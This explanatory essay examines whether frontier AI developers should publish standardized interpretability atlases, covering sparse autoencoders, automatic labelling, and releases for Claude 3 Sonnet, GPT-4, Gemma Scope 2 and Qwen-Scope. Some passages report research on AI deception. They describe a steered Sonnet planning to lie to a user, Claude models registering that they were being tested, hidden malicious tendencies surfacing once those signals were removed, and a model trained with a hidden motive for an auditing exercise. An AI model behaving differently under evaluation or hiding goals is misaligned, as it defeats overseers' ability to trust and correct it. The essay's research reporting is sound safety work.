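# Should frontier AI developers publish standardized interpretability atlases of their models?

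## What an interpretability atlas contains

An interpretability atlas is a public, searchable catalogue of the parts that researchers have found inside an AI model. Each entry describes one part and gives evidence of what the part responds to and how it affects the model's output. Atlases already exist for some models whose weights anyone can download. Under the proposal, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, would publish standardized atlases of their own models.

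Developers design the training process that gives a model its abilities, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that in almost all cases they do not understand the resulting mechanisms. An outsider who suspects that a model has learned something dangerous can do little besides question it. An interpretability atlas would catalogue the model's internals, providing evidence that does not depend on the model's answers.

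Critics can object that the catalogued parts may not be the ones the model uses and that the descriptions may be wrong. They can also object that the files outsiders need to check a catalogue may help people who want to alter the model, and that somebody has to pay for the work. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which released a large open set of such material for Google's Gemma 2 models, itself calls the underlying technique immature. How much each objection matters depends on exactly what a developer would publish.

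### Activations, neurons and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model from Google, the main activation at each layer has 3,584 numbers, and none of them is labeled.

Researchers first tried to interpret single neurons, the computing units built into the network. This mostly worked poorly because, as Sharkey and colleagues recount, neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. On this view, the natural unit to interpret is a feature, which is a direction in the space of activations, or a fixed pattern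 across all the activation values. The company Goodfire has since argued, with its own neuron atlas, that single neurons may suffice after all.

To find features they train a second model, a sparse autoencoder or SAE, on the first model's activations. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, set out the version that Anthropic applied to its model Claude 3 Sonnet. In slightly simplified notation, encoding an activation x gives a list of feature strengths f:

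f = ReLU(E·x + b)

Here E is a table of learned weights with one row per feature, b is a learned list of offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Decoding turns the strengths back into an approximate activation x̂:

x̂ = D·f + c

Each column of D is one feature's decoder vector, the list of numbers that gives its direction, and c is another learned offset. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, on average over a great many activations:

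loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes each feature in proportion to its strength times the length of its decoder vector d, and the constant λ sets the weight of this penalty. Without the penalty, the SAE could use thousands of features at once and explain nothing. Other designs enforce sparsity differently. Lieberum and colleagues penalize the number of active features, whatever their strength, while *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) keeps only the 50 or 100 strongest features and sets the rest to zero.

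In a toy example, the activation is x = (6, 1, 3, 4) and the dictionary has six features. The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder and subtracts 1 from every match, and c is zero.

| Feature | Decoder vector | Match with x | After subtracting 1 | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0.8, −0.6) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
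| 5 | (−0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | −2.8 | −3.8 | 0 |
| 6 | (−0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) | −3 | −4 | 0 |

The match is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers; for feature 3 it is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. Only features 1 and 3 are active. The reconstruction is 5 × (1, 0, 0, 0) + 4 × (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) = (5, 0, 2.4, 3.2), which differs from the original by (1, 1, 0.6, 0.8). The squared error is 1 + 1 + 0.36 + 0.64 = 3. With λ = 0.1, the sparsity penalty adds 0.9, so the loss is 3.9.

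The standard summary of such errors is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the squared error divided by the squared distance of the activations from their average. If the average here is zero, the squared distance is 36 + 1 + 9 + 16 = 62, and the dictionary leaves 3/62, or about 4.8%, unexplained. In practice, researchers compute both quantities over many thousands of activations. The atlas omits whatever remains unexplained, because no feature accounts for it.

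### One record, field by field

The largest public host of these catalogues is Neuronpedia, an open-source website. One of its records describes a feature in Gemma 2 2B, the smallest of the Gemma 2 models. The record's identifier is gemma-2-2b@20-gemmascope-res-16k:7064, which follows the site's order of model, dictionary and feature number. The dictionary has 16,384 features and covers the residual stream (the running list of numbers that each layer adds to) at layer 20. The number 7064 is only the feature's position in that dictionary.

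A record normally includes top activating examples, which are the passages that activate the feature most strongly, with the responsible tokens highlighted. For one feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet, the examples come from the 20 passages in their data with the strongest activation, and they repeatedly mention the Golden Gate Bridge. Frequency is given as a density, the share of tokens on which the feature is active. For example, feature 7064 is active on 0.142% of tokens, or about one in 700.

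The next item is the automatic label, a short description that a language model wrote. Feature 7064 has three, from three different models. One refers to code that fetches data from an online service and handles the response; the others are "Inside JSON responses" and "structured response data". The labels overlap but are different claims. If the feature also fired on responses in other formats, "Inside JSON responses" would be false, but "structured response data" would not. Some labels also have a score. On Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* page, a language model assigns scores of up to 100.

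The record also lists the tokens that the feature's direction would make more or less likely if the model went straight from layer 20 to choosing its next token, as an estimate of the feature's effect on output. Feature 7064 makes "response", "result" and "JsonResponse" more likely. This agrees with the labels and comes from a separate calculation, so it gives them some support. The page omits the decoder vector, but the configuration field identifies the file that contains it.

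Other records are much poorer. One on Neuronpedia, from Google's later release Gemma Scope 2, has the label "high density, focus, risk", no score, a frequency that rounds to 0.000%, and a list of favoured tokens that are mostly punctuation marks and digits. It is hard to say what observation would prove that label wrong.

### How models write and grade the labels

Nobody can read millions of features by hand, so the labelling is automatic. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a typical procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran 10 million tokens of text through the model and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they showed a language model 40 short passages with the activating tokens marked and asked it to describe what the passages had in common. They estimated the cost at $200 per million features.

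The choice of passages affects the labels. When Paulo and colleagues used only the strongest examples, the labels were specific but often failed to cover weaker activations. Sampling evenly from strong to weak sometimes gave labels too broad to be informative. Some features have no simple description in terms of input. For example, one feature in Gemma 2 9B causes the model to produce words related to reputation, but the passages that activate it share no obvious theme.

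A label is graded by how well a second language model can use it to predict the feature's behaviour on other passages, without seeing the feature's activations. In simulation scoring, the second model predicts the feature's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. In detection scoring, it predicts only which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether those tokens are the ones that activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues added intervention scoring for features like the reputation one. This method strengthens the feature in the model being studied as it generates text, then tests whether that text makes the label easier to guess.

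Machine graders seem to agree with people on the narrow question of whether a passage should activate a feature with a given label. *C²R* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini matched human judges 97.3% of the time, though the correlation between them was only 0.74. But a competent grader can still pass a bad entry. In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three interpretability researchers sorted all 16,384 features of one Gemma 2 9B dictionary and put between 45% and 51% in the "well-explained" category. The most common failure was a feature whose activating passages had no coherent pattern. When score thresholds replaced the experts' judgment, 58% of those incoherent features passed as well explained.

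The figure of roughly half is a rough estimate for one layer of one model. Each expert gave a final category to only about 85 to 106 features by hand, and a classifier extended those judgments to the rest. Against a more careful reference set, which one author prepared with help from a language model, the hand labels scored 0.60 to 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the classifier's labels scored 0.23 to 0.29. Even so, the estimate leaves little reason to trust a label without checking it.

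Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into decomposition, description and validation. They rightly treat a description, such as a label in an atlas, as a hypothesis about what a component does. If it fails its tests, either the description or the decomposition has to change. An atlas with automatic labels has completed the first two steps. Outsiders could contribute most to validation, but how much they can do depends on what the developer provides.

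### Four levels of release

A developer could publish as little as the labels. Readers could then search for entries about, say, deception or bioweapons and learn that the developer's software had attached those words to something in the model, but they could not check any of the entries.

If the developer publishes labels with examples, a reader can at least compare the two, or have a different language model write its own labels from the same examples. These checks catch vague labels and some wrong ones. They do not show how a feature behaves on text the developer left out, and *Announcing Neuronpedia*, the post that introduced the site, warns that the strongest examples can mislead.

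Decoder vectors let a reader measure the angle between any two features and look for entries that are suspiciously close together. Kim and colleagues found such a pair this way. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. Each label looked accurate when read alone, but anyone who relied on the first label to find every "sta" word would have missed one of the most common.

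A decoder vector is also a control. Steering, in the form that the Qwen Team give it, replaces an activation h with

h′ = h + αd

where d is the decoder vector and α sets the strength, positive to amplify the feature and negative to suppress it. In the toy case, adding feature 3 with α = 10 turns (6, 1, 3, 4) into (6, 1, 9, 12), and the model carries on from there. The Qwen Team used this on a model that had slipped into Chinese while answering an English prompt: they found a strongly active Chinese-language feature, suppressed it, and the stray Chinese disappeared. An experiment of that sort tests whether a feature causes the behaviour its label suggests, which no number of example passages can establish.

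Adding a decoder vector to a model's activations requires running the model with access to those activations. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model by downloading its trained numbers. Readers can use a closed model only through the developer's service, which normally returns text but not activations. They can still compare the angles between a closed model's published decoder vectors, but they have no activations to add the vectors to.

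The fullest release includes the whole dictionary, with its encoder, and live steering. Readers can then enter their own text to see whether a feature activates, as Neuronpedia allows for the features it hosts. One of Kim and colleagues' experts, who had only fixed examples, asked to be able to do this. Readers can also look for counterexamples to a label, relabel the dictionary using other data and measure the unexplained variance. The largest existing releases, Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope, contain full dictionaries for open-weight models. For a closed model, the developer would have to host the experiments, and outsiders would have to trust that the hosted model is the one being sold. As of October 2026, Neuronpedia listed only models with public weights.

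### What "standardized" could mean

"Standardized" could refer to an atlas's file format, its quality measures, or the coordinates used to express its features. Some of these are much harder to standardize than others.

A common file format nearly exists. Neuronpedia publishes a schema for attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another to produce an output, and a tool that checks whether a file conforms. Developers could easily agree on a similar format for feature records. This would make catalogues easy to load side by side but do little to make them comparable. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the main open releases and lists differences in both training data and coverage. Gemma Scope and Qwen-Scope learned their dictionaries from proprietary text, while Llama Scope used a public dataset. Qwen-Scope covers only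 the residual stream, while the other two also cover several other positions in each layer.

Common quality measures would be more useful, but the field has not settled on any. Lieberum and colleagues noted in 2024 that there was no consensus on how to judge a dictionary, and more recent work has undermined two of the obvious candidates, one of which is the label score. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the text corpus, the random draw of passages, the labelling model and the wording of the labels, and found that these choices together affected scores more than the SAE's design did. For simulation scores on one small model, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the SAE design for less than 7%. The ten best-scoring features from one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best from another. A developer could therefore improve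 its published average without changing the dictionary. The paper proposes a reporting checklist that covers the corpus, the number of passages and how they were selected, the number of draws, the labelling model and its version, and at least one measure of stability.

The other candidate is unexplained variance. Suppose the first number in the toy activation were 1,000 instead of 6. The same dictionary would make the same error of 3 out of about a million, so it would explain 99.9997% of the variance. On the other three numbers, it would still miss 2 parts in 26, or 7.7%. Real models do contain such large values. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained dictionaries on the open model Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% unexplained once they excluded a single dominant direction. The distortion was far milder in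 Gemma Scope 2, where the unexplained share roughly doubled. A standard could address this by requiring developers to report unexplained variance both with and without dominant directions.

The most ambitious reading of "standardized" is that all atlases use common coordinates. Feature 7064 in one dictionary is unrelated to feature 7064 in another, and even two training runs on the same model and data may share only about 30% of their features. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) proposes a solution in which a single feature library is trained once on a panel of models, and each new model is attached to it through a fitted linear map. If this worked on frontier models, a regulator could ask every company how strongly the same numbered feature responds to the same set of prompts. Shared file formats and quality scores alone would not make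 that comparison possible.

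## Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4: partial catalogues of closed models

Before 2024, researchers had trained sparse autoencoders mostly on small language models, and it was unclear whether the technique would work on a large commercial one. Anthropic and OpenAI both showed that it could. On May 21, 2024, Templeton and colleagues described three feature dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model at the time, and on June 6 OpenAI announced one for GPT-4. Both companies put some of their features on public websites, so the two cases show how much developers of closed models have been willing to publish voluntarily.

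### Three dictionaries for one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet

All three Claude dictionaries describe the residual stream at the model's middle layer. Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream partly because it took less compute to work with than the neurons, and the middle layer because they expected to find abstract concepts there. They counted a feature as dead if it never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

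| Dictionary | Features | Dead | Live features (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The largest dictionary is eight times the size of the middle one but has only about four times as many live features. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and these features explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The catalogue therefore leaves out up to 35% of the variance, even for this one layer.

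Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but the 34M dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. Roughly, a concept had an even chance of getting its own feature if it appeared once in every N tokens of training text, where N is the number of live features. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with about a billion live features to have that chance. This is a problem for a safety catalogue because some of the most dangerous knowledge is presumably rare. Templeton and colleagues point out that the model may still represent such a concept by combining several more common features, but nobody could find it by searching the labels. They thought the full set of features was probably orders of magnitude larger than what they had found, and that finding every feature in every layer with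 their methods would take much more computing power than training Sonnet did.

### The safety-relevant features

An appendix lists about 90 features that might matter for safety, under eleven headings that include deception, power-seeking, weapons of mass destruction and software vulnerabilities. Claude wrote most of the feature descriptions. One feature responds to text about engineering viruses to make them more transmissible or virulent, and another to text about people biding their time or pretending to be something they are not. Others are less obviously related to danger, such as one for the computer game *Universal Paperclips*.

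The researchers found features like these by searching for them. They typically gave Sonnet several prompts on a topic, kept the features that were active on all of them, and discarded any that were also active on contrasting prompts. Because the features were selected this way, the list does not show how common they are.

The team also steered Sonnet by holding some of these features at artificially high values. With the scam-email feature at ten times its highest observed value, Sonnet wrote a scam email it would normally have refused to write. With an unsafe-code feature at five times its maximum, it wrote a program with a buffer overflow, a classic security flaw. With a secrecy feature at five times its maximum, it planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user.

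These experiments provide little evidence about Sonnet's ordinary behaviour, since the effects typically appeared only at values outside the range the features reach on normal text. Templeton and colleagues say the list as a whole is similarly limited, because a model can have a feature for lying from having read about lies, without being prone to lie. They add that their work does not show that any of the features are useful for safety.

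The web version of the paper links each feature's number to a page in a public feature browser. Templeton and colleagues print only a few of the passages that activate a feature most strongly, while the browser also shows a larger random sample that includes weaker activations. An interactive map places features with similar decoder vectors close together. All the passages come from two public research datasets, neither of which contains the dialogue format people use with Claude. A feature that matters mainly in conversations with users could therefore look vague or misleading in the browser.

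At least one important feature has no link. When a user asked how to make methamphetamine, the feature that contributed most to Sonnet's refusal was a general one for harmful content, active on text about drugs, violence and abuse. The paper leaves out the feature's examples because they are unpleasant to read. The omission is understandable, but a safety researcher would particularly want to examine a feature involved in refusals.

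### Sixteen million features of GPT-4

OpenAI's dictionary also covers a single layer, five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained it on 40 billion tokens and gave it 16 million features. Changes to the training method kept dead features to 7% of the total, by the same definition Anthropic used. That leaves about 15 million live features, more than in Anthropic's nominally larger dictionary.

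The paper also measures how much the dictionary misses. The researchers replaced GPT-4's activations at that layer with the dictionary's reconstructions and ran the rest of the model on them. Its next-token predictions dropped to about the level of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

The same dictionary scores much better on an older measure, which compares the damage done by the reconstruction with the damage from setting the activations to zero. By that measure, it recovers 98.2% of the model's performance. Gao and colleagues distrust this figure because zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that even a poor dictionary scores well. Both numbers are correct, but if an atlas standard let developers choose, most would presumably report the 98.2%.

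The public viewer showed documents in which a given feature was active. One feature in OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) activates on phrases about things, especially people, being flawed. Its passages cover badly behaved toddlers, imperfect software and the corruption of churches, so the description seems fair. But OpenAI acknowledged that many other features activated with no clear pattern or on text unrelated to their usual concept, and that it had no good way to check its interpretations. It also suggested that a full map of a frontier model might need billions or even trillions of features.

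### What the companies released and what they kept

Measured against the four levels of release, the two companies stopped at nearly the same point.

| Level of release | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Yes, for selected features | Yes, for selected features |
| Examples | Yes, in the feature browser | Yes, in the viewer |
| Decoder vectors | No, only a map based on them | No |
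| Full dictionary and live steering | No, apart from a temporary demonstration of one feature | No |

The exception in the last row is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Sonnet with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to it in May 2024. Users could see how that feature affected the model, but they could not choose a different feature.

OpenAI released more for GPT-2 small, a much smaller and older model whose weights were already public. It published its training code and a full set of dictionaries, so other researchers can test the method thoroughly. But Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, so results on GPT-2 small are a poor guide to the quality of the GPT-4 dictionary.

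Neither company explained why it withheld its dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues say that Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons", and they link this to omitting the model's size, leaving the units off some graphs and showing a simplified version of how the model divides text into tokens. They do not say that the same reasons apply to the dictionaries, although they may well. OpenAI lists what it is sharing but gives no reason for leaving out the GPT-4 dictionary.

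### Newer tools, mostly shown on open models

Anthropic has more recently developed two tools for reading individual activations. Both have yielded findings about closed Claude models, but neither produces a catalogue like those from 2024.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a system that translates activations into ordinary sentences. The system uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, estimates the original activation from that description alone. Anthropic trains the two together, rewarding descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The verbalizer writes a new description for each activation, so readers have no fixed list of features to search.

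Anthropic used the tool in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before deployment. The main finding was that the tool's descriptions sometimes showed signs that Claude registered it was being tested. These signs appeared 16% of the time in one test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, although Claude never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and under 1% for real conversations whose users had agreed to let Anthropic train on them.

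The low figure for real conversations suggests that the verbalizer does not simply mention the subject at random. It is harder to rule out that the verbalizer, which is itself a copy of Claude, might infer from the details encoded in an activation that a scenario is artificial, even if the model under study had not. Anthropic acknowledges that the descriptions can be wrong. One of them quoted a phrase about a white jacket that did not appear in the text. The company therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods.

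The descriptions can still be useful as leads. In a separate test, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation, and auditors tried to identify the single motive behind the model's odd behaviour. Auditors with the tool found the answer 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the relevant training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other interpretability tools.

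The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026, asks which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines it in two steps. The first measures how a small change in the activation h at one layer and position t would change the final layer's activation at the same position and every later one, t′. Averaging these effects over positions and a thousand prompts gives a single table of numbers, J, for each layer:

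J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

The second step multiplies an activation by J and passes the result through the model's normal output stage:

lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(J·h))

Here norm rescales the numbers, U is the table the model uses to score every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the lens picked up "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

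This avoids one weakness of the 2024 catalogues, because each direction is tied to a token from the start and no second model has to invent a label. However, the basic version can name only concepts that fit in one token, and its readings are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model. It also allows a causal test of the findings about evaluations. During some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the corresponding directions, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies that had been hidden. This is better evidence that the model was using the information than a written description alone.

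Almost all the public demonstrations use open models. Neuronpedia hosts interactive versions of both tools for models with public weights, and Anthropic has released its training code and several trained natural language autoencoders for open models. An autoencoder trained for Claude would be harder to release than a feature dictionary, because it consists of two modified copies of Claude. The exception among the demonstrations is the Jacobian lens paper, which lets readers explore readings from Sonnet 4.5 by layer and token, but only for prompts that Anthropic selected.

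### What an outsider could check

In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, Aizi (2024) tried to check the Claude catalogue using only what Anthropic had published, starting with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Anthropic had asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to grade how well passages matched the feature's label, and had plotted the grades against activation strength. Reading that graph by eye, Aizi concluded that the label fitted only very strong activations, which made up less than 10% of the total, and that the bridge was irrelevant to a typical passage where the feature was active.

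Anthropic had already reported that weaker activations were less specific, and argued that the strongest ones influence behaviour most. That is a reasonable defence of the label for steering, but it is less useful for an alarm meant to sound whenever a feature is active. Aizi gives the example of shutting down an AI when its code-error feature fires too often. A low threshold would cause many false alarms, and a high one would miss some real errors.

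Aizi's second check was limited to the features Anthropic had published. The safety appendix lists 22 features from the 1M dictionary, and Aizi looked for a related feature among those listed from the 34M dictionary. Only 7 of the 22 had one, which Aizi took as evidence that the method does not find the same features consistently. A commenter objected that the appendix was probably not exhaustive, and bet at 80% confidence that counterparts existed for at least some of the other 15. The commenter added that nobody could look for them without Anthropic's support.

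The commenter's objection is strong because the tally compares selections from the two dictionaries, not the full dictionaries. Published decoder vectors would have largely resolved it. Both dictionaries describe the same layer, so anyone could have searched the larger one for the closest match to each of the 22 vectors. Anthropic could make such comparisons itself, and reported that one San Francisco feature in the 1M dictionary became two in the 4M and eleven in the 34M.

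Other checks required access to the model. Aizi suggested searching a large body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and counting how often the feature failed to activate. This requires the encoder and Sonnet's activations, which outsiders did not have. Outsiders also had to guess the ratio of features to numbers in an activation, because Anthropic had not disclosed Sonnet's size. Aizi estimated that the ratio was at least about 30 to 1 for the smallest dictionary, based partly on a prediction market on the size of a different Claude model.

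The GPT-4 viewer had similar limits. A reader could judge whether a feature's passages had anything in common, but could not reproduce the 10% compute figure without running GPT-4 with the dictionary inserted. The newer findings about Claude are no easier to check. Researchers can test natural language autoencoders on open models to see how often the descriptions are wrong there, but they cannot recalculate the 26% figure for SWE-bench Verified without Claude's activations.

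## Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope: complete catalogues for open-weight models

Outsiders could check little about Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4 because they lacked the models' activations. Anyone with enough hardware can compute an open-weight model's activations, and two developers have published full sets of dictionaries for such models. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 for its Gemma 3 models in December 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen Team released Qwen-Scope in April 2026. These are the closest existing examples of a developer publishing an atlas of its own models. Both consist mainly of trained weights, and the searchable pages with labels and examples are on Neuronpedia.

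### What Gemma Scope 2 covers

In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe dictionaries for all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They trained SAEs at three positions in every layer: the residual stream, the output of the attention heads (which move information between tokens) and the output of the MLP (which then processes each token separately). Each position has dictionaries of 16,384 and 262,144 features, both in two versions that average about 10 and about 100 active features per token. That makes nearly 1.7 million features per layer, or roughly 104 million across the 62 layers of the largest model.

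Four layers of each model, spaced from a quarter to 85% of the way through, have extra dictionaries. Some have a million features, and for one combination of size and sparsity the team repeated the training with different random seeds. The repeats are especially useful in an atlas because they let readers see which features reappear when only the random seed changes.

The first Gemma Scope covered every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models but only selected layers of the largest. Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of every model, and it adds dictionaries for the instruction-tuned versions, which are the ones people chat with. The team made these by continuing to train the original dictionaries on Gemma's own answers to user prompts from two public datasets. For studying how a model treats its users, this improves on the Claude 3 Sonnet browser, which had no dialogue.

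The other main addition helps researchers trace computation. An SAE can show that a concept is present at some point in the model, but it cannot show how the model got there. A transcoder instead predicts the MLP's output from its input x. Many of the transcoders in Gemma Scope 2 use this form:

ŷ = D·f + c + S·x

D, f and c mean the same as in an SAE. The new term, S·x, is a direct path that handles the linear part of the MLP's computation, leaving the features to account for the rest. McDougall and colleagues found that adding it improved the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity.

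Some dictionaries span several layers, so that a concept spread over those layers can have one entry instead of several. One kind, the cross-layer transcoder, covers the whole model. Its parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers, which is presumably why the team trained cross-layer transcoders only for the 270M and 1B models.

### How good the Gemma dictionaries are

McDougall and colleagues measured unexplained variance and, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, how much a dictionary's reconstructions damage the model's next-token predictions. Unexplained variance was about the same at all three positions, but reconstructions in the residual stream consistently damaged predictions more. This makes sense, because everything the later layers receive passes through the residual stream. If a standard required only unexplained variance, the published results would not show this difference.

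Gemma Scope 2 also reports how often each feature was active. Features active on a large share of tokens tend to be harder to interpret, and an extra training penalty eliminated all those active on more than 10%. Labels were evaluated with a version of detection scoring, and rarer features scored somewhat higher. The graphs of label scores cover only the 1B model, so they give little indication of how far to trust the labels on the 27B model.

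By then the team had its own doubts about SAEs, and it listed comparisons with simpler methods among the problems it hoped others would work on.

### Qwen-Scope and its four uses

Qwen-Scope covers seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 35 billion parameters. Each model has two groups of dictionaries, one that keeps the 50 strongest features for each token and one that keeps the 100 strongest. Each group has one residual-stream dictionary per layer, for a total of 14 groups and 544 dictionaries.

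Two of the models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these two, the group that keeps 100 features also has dictionaries four times as large as the other group's, so a reader cannot tell whether a difference between the groups comes from the sparsity setting or from dictionary size.

*Qwen-Scope* reports almost no dead features, but it gives no figures for unexplained variance, damage to predictions or label accuracy. The Qwen Team dropped activations with extremely large values from the training data. Most of the report describes what a developer can do with the dictionaries.

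**Steering.** Besides suppressing stray Chinese, the team amplified a feature for classical Chinese while a model continued a modern story, and the model switched to a classical literary style. Each result is a single example, so the two don't show how often steering works.

**Benchmark analysis.** The team treated the features that a test question activates as a rough list of the abilities it calls on. Suppose a benchmark has N questions that together activate F different features, and let c(n) be the average share of those features that n randomly chosen questions activate. The redundancy score is

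redundancy = (c(1) + c(2) + … + c(N)) / F

The redundancy score is high if a few questions already activate most of the features, and if F is small for the number of questions. The team also measured redundancy directly, by testing how well random subsets of the questions reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of 26 model checkpoints. Across 17 benchmarks, the rank correlation between the two measures was about 0.85, which is high for a score that needs no test results.

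Both measures tend to rise with the number of questions, so benchmark size may explain part of the agreement. It can't explain all of it, because one benchmark with 26,529 questions had relatively low redundancy.

The team also found that MATH, a set of competition problems, activates 63% of the features that GSM8K, an easier set, activates. It concluded that a test suite that includes MATH could safely drop GSM8K. That conclusion seems too strong, because MATH doesn't activate the remaining features, which are more than a third of GSM8K's total.

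The team built a toxic-text detector from features that were active on many more toxic examples than clean ones. The detector flagged a text if any of these features was active anywhere in it. With ten features or fewer, it had an F1 score above 0.90 in English (F1 combines misses and false alarms, and its maximum is 1). The English features worked less well in Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. The team did not report results for an ordinary trained classifier on the same texts, so it is unclear whether the dictionaries improve accuracy.

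In a second data experiment, the team looked for safety-related features in Qwen3-8B that a sample of safety training data never activated. They generated new examples from the features' descriptions and kept only those that activated the features. The last row of the table shows the result of training on a mixture of real and new examples.

| Safety training data | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Safety accuracy |
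|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 real examples | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 120,000 real examples | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |
| 4,000 real and 4,000 feature-based | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |

The team emphasizes that 8,000 examples did nearly as well as 120,000. But compared with 8,000 real examples, the whole gain came from the model refusing fewer harmless requests. If anything, the model became slightly easier to misuse.

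**Training.** To stop models slipping into the wrong language, the team penalized the relevant language features during fine-tuning. In one setting, slips into Chinese fell from 0.81% of responses to 0.22% for Qwen3-1.7B, but only from 0.96% to 0.66% for Qwen3-8B.

Another experiment targeted endless repetition, which is too rare for ordinary reinforcement learning to correct well. The team amplified repetition features so that one answer in each group of attempts was likely to be repetitive and could be penalized in training. Repetition then fell much faster than under ordinary training.

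The same features were active during harmful repetition and when a model properly repeated a user's question or a list of answer choices, though the team had expected the two to involve different features. Someone who looked only at the failures might have labelled these features "endless repetition", which would have seemed right but been too narrow. Suppressing them throughout training might have damaged the model's ability to repeat text when it should.

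These experiments give a developer commercial reasons to build a catalogue, such as cheaper testing and better training data, but little reason to publish one.

### The prohibition on Qwen-Scope's model cards

The model cards and the report prohibit using interpretability tools "for non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities". They also forbid spreading harmful information, including pornographic, violent or discriminatory content and anything contrary to "socialist core values". Violators automatically lose their authorization, and the project's owner has the final say on what the terms mean.

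Alibaba could do little to enforce this against most users. Anyone can download the files and steer a model on private hardware without Alibaba knowing, and users who lose authorization still have their copies. Alibaba would have a better chance of enforcing it against a business that openly sold a product based on the dictionaries.

Even then, the wording could prohibit a sort of use that the Qwen Team recommends to developers. Suppressing a language feature to fix a commercial chatbot, for example, is arguably a non-scientific interference with the model's capabilities. Google's licence, CC-BY-4.0, has no comparable restriction and requires little more than credit.

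### Comparing a Gemma feature with a Qwen feature

| | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen-Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five sizes of Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B |
| Versions | Base and instruction-tuned | Base for six, instruction-tuned for one |
| Positions, at every layer | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output, transcoders | Residual stream |
| Features per dictionary | 16,384 or 262,144; up to a million at four layers | 32,768 to 131,072 |
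| Active features per token | Average of 10 or 100; also 50 or 150 at four layers | The strongest 50 or 100 |
| Training text | Google's pretraining data, plus chats | Alibaba's pretraining data |
| Repeat runs | For some settings | None listed |
| Quality measures | Unexplained variance, damage to predictions, frequency, label scores | Almost no dead features |
| Terms | CC-BY-4.0 | Restrictions on purpose and content |

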